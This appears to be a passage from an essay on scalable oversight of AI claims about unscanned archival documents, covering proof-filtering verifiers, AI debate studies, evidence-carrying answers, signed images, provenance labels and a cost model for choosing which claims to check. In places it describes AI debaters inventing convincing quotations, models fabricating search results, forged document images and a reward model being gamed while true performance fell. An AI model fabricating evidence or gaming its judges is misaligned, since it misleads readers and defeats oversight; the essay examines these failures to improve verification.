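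Even if somebody photographs the letter, an AI judge may disregard it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that AI judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The researchers created these conflicts artificially by swapping answers, but documents from a newly opened box can create real conflicts, and historians value those documents most when they contradict published accounts.

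### Filtering claims before an expert looks

An AI judge could be useful without settling claims if it discarded the obviously bad ones and left the rest to experts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to mathematical proofs. The goal is to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting very few valid ones, since valid proofs of hard problems are rare.

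The OSVerify system first has a model divide a proof into smaller and smaller parts and list possible errors in each. A model then considers each suspected error 16 times and votes on whether it is serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if any suspected error gets enough votes. Checking one suspected error was easier than judging a whole proof, which fits Leike's point about bugs in a large code base.

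The comparison method, voting, had the same model judge the whole proof 16 times. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of valid ones:

| Proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, competition problems | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof, research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

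These figures are somewhat inflated because Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds using the test proofs. In a fairer test on the Putnam problems, they set the threshold beforehand using other proofs. The version without extra training still rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and only 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none. OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main results still held after correction.

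The paper gives a formula for how much expert work such a filter saves. If a share p of the candidates is valid, and the filter rejects a share t of the invalid ones and f of the valid ones, experts have to review

1 + (1−p)(1−t) / (p(1−f))

candidates for each valid one they find. On the earlier assumption that one in ten of a chatbot's archival references is real, finding each real one at Kew takes ten reviews and costs £249. A filter as good as OSVerify in the fairer test (t = 0.776, f = 0.04) would reduce that to 3.1 reviews, or £77.

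An archival filter would do much worse than one for proofs, because a false reference to folder 6 can't be detected from the reference alone, as a mistake in a proof can be from the proof. If catalogues and published works expose only 5% of the false references, and the filter never rejects a real one, finding each real reference still takes 9.55 reviews on average and costs £238.

### Debate between AI systems

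In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge can reach an answer they couldn't have worked out alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds of at most 150 words each. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

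| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. A chatbot trained on raters' approval resembles the single adviser, so the result supports the idea that adding an opponent would help.

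Later results are more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters had no private source and argued about little-known scientific developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate, but didn't improve with a single adviser. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

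*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied code and logic puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem. One model proposed an answer and another criticized it. This helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

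Some judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made stronger ones slightly worse.

Suppose two models debate whether Tarrant wrote his letter. Neither has seen folder 6, so neither the critic nor the judge can check claims about its contents. If one side makes up a fluent quotation, no program can check it. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were less accurate when debaters couldn't use verified quotations, and that the judges sometimes accepted unverified ones despite their instructions. They also warn that without verified evidence, the debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story.

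The judge could adopt a strict rule that a claim without verified evidence loses. The sceptic would win every debate about an unscanned letter, even when the letter is real. If half the letters are real, the rule gives the right verdict half the time, no better than tossing a coin. A debate might still draw the judge's attention to a staff list or a gap in the catalogue, but a single critic with a search tool could do that with less work.

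Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in earlier experiments shrank when the judge could also read the passage. This suggests that part of the benefit came from debaters fetching evidence, which neither debater can do when the evidence is in folder 6.

### Making the model prove its claims

Another approach is to reward a claim only if it comes with evidence, such as a quotation, an image or a link to the record. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to support its answers with quotations from web pages. Chatbots with web search and some archives' own assistants now routinely cite their sources. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it.

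*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) takes the idea further by proposing that models break their reasoning into claims that can later be checked against reality, and earn rewards according to the results. In a small training experiment with programs that a computer could run, a fixed reward model gave rising scores while the programs' real performance fell by 90%. When the researchers kept updating the reward model with a 10% stream of real results, final performance was six times as high as with the fixed one.

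Exact quotations are the easiest evidence to check when the text is online. They can still mislead, as Irving's use of Himmler's genuine telephone log showed. There is usually no line to quote for a negative claim, such as that Tarrant never complained of smugglers.

The model can't supply any of this evidence for an unscanned letter, because it can't visit the archive at Kew. Somebody would have to pay about £31 and wait about six weeks for a copy, then read it. Wiki Education's staff can reasonably ask a student for the passage behind a claim, since the student is supposed to have read it. A chatbot that has never seen the letter can only leave the claim out or make something up.

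If a model had to supply evidence for every claim, it would have to leave out Tarrant's letter until somebody photographed it, even though the letter would then be easy to check. This loss is similar to what Reddy M and Karmakar call the "legibility tax", meaning the valid ideas that a system loses when it accepts only what fits a checkable format.

Requiring a model to link to its evidence favors popular records, because archives scan those first. Suppose the evidence on smuggling consists of 600 local customs letters, of which 2% are online, and 400 Treasury papers, of which 50% are online. The model can cite only 12 of the letters and 200 of the papers. Local letters make up 60% of the evidence but under 6% of what the model can cite. Even if every sentence in its answer were accurate, the answer would mainly reflect the Treasury's view of smuggling.

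Developers can reduce the damage by rewarding unsupported claims the same as abstentions instead of penalizing them. The model could then still suggest that the Whitby letters might be worth searching, as long as it presented this as a lead. Historians such as Waddington have found leads like this useful.

### Forged images

A rule that accepts images gives people and models an incentive to forge them. Image generators can produce a picture of an old letter, and a rater who has never seen Tarrant's handwriting has nothing to compare it with. Examining the picture more closely is therefore a weak defence. It is safer to accept only images that come directly from the archive.

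If the image is on the archive's website, a program can download it directly. An archive could digitally sign the copies it sends to customers, so that anyone could confirm that a file came from the archive and has not been changed since. A researcher's own phone photographs would have no signature, so unless the archive offered to certify them, the rule would reject honest evidence from people who had visited the archive.

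A signature also covers only the image. It doesn't show that a model read the handwriting correctly or that the rumour Tarrant passed on was true.

### Labelling claims by how they could be checked

A developer who can't get the evidence can at least tell the reader what is missing. A label on each claim could state which of these applies:

- A program matched the quotation to an online source.
- A published work cites the document.
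- The catalogue lists the box, but nobody has checked the contents.
- No search found the collection.

The Tarrant claim would get the third label at best. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI agents, labels its own claims in a similar way. An appendix grades the evidence for each claim from A (established) to E (unverified or perishable) and notes whether the paper's main argument would still hold if the claim were false.

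The software that ran the searches should assign the labels, because a model that invents a letter could just as easily invent a successful catalogue search. Ticks from several models would be a poor substitute. Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing that Claude, Gemini and GPT have each confirmed points such as factual accuracy. But if the claims concern letters the models haven't read, all three could easily be making the same guess. Cunningham has also argued that an author's reputation will matter more where the truth depends on facts out in the world that are hard to check, as in archives.

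### Which claims should a specialist check?

Labels show which claims need an archive visit, but no developer could pay for all the visits. A simple way to choose which claims to check is to multiply the probability that a claim is wrong by the harm the error would do, then divide by the cost of checking it. The probabilities and harms below are invented, and most of the costs come from the earlier Kew examples.

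| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Cost to check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrant's letter, in a minister's speech | 90% | £2,000 | £24.92 | 72 |
| A letter in one of 40 boxes that would settle a land dispute | 30% | £50,000 | £1,464.92 | 10.2 |
| The date of a Cabinet meeting, in a textbook | 5% | £100 | £0.50 | 10.0 |
| The deputy collector's name, on a museum label | 20% | £300 | £15.00 | 4.0 |
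| Tarrant's letter, in a family tree | 90% | £20 | £24.92 | 0.7 |

A score of 1 means a check costs as much as the harm it is expected to prevent. With £1,500, the developer could check the top three claims for £1,490.34. With £100, the developer couldn't afford to check the land dispute, and would do best to check the speech, the textbook and the museum label. The family tree isn't worth checking on either budget. Its reference is just as doubtful as the minister's, but a mistake in it would do much less harm.

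The formula assumes that a check always reveals an error. A search of 32 boxes out of 40 might miss an error, so the score for the land dispute should be lower. If the search would reveal only half the errors, the score falls to 5.1, below the textbook's.

The probability of error is the least reliable figure. If an AI judge wrongly put it at 3% for the land dispute instead of 30%, the score would drop to 1.0 and the most harmful mistake in the table might go unchecked. Kohli points out that disagreement between models is a poor warning sign because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli also describes an alternative, Trust-or-Escalate, which sends a case to a person when a single model isn't confident enough.

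A judge's confidence can be a good guide when the judge has evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges who had read a debate were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. But those debates contained verified quotations. For archival claims, the developer would need to estimate error rates from random audits of similar claims, including some with low scores.

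A historian who wants one good find should rank leads differently. Cunningham mentions a standard economic model in which a searcher pays to learn what each option is worth. The model ranks leads by W − c/q, where W is what the lead would be worth if real, c is the cost of checking it and q is the probability that it is real. A lead worth £1,000 with a one in ten chance of being real scores about £751 if a check costs £24.92. One worth £800 with an even chance scores £678 if a check costs £61. The historian should try the less likely lead first, because it costs less to check and the other lead will still be there if it fails.

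Ranking by harm leaves out many small mistakes. If 10,000 people each put a claim like the family-tree one in their records, the expected harm is £180,000, but checking all the claims separately would cost £249,200. The developer would do better to label each claim as unchecked or train the model not to make such claims.
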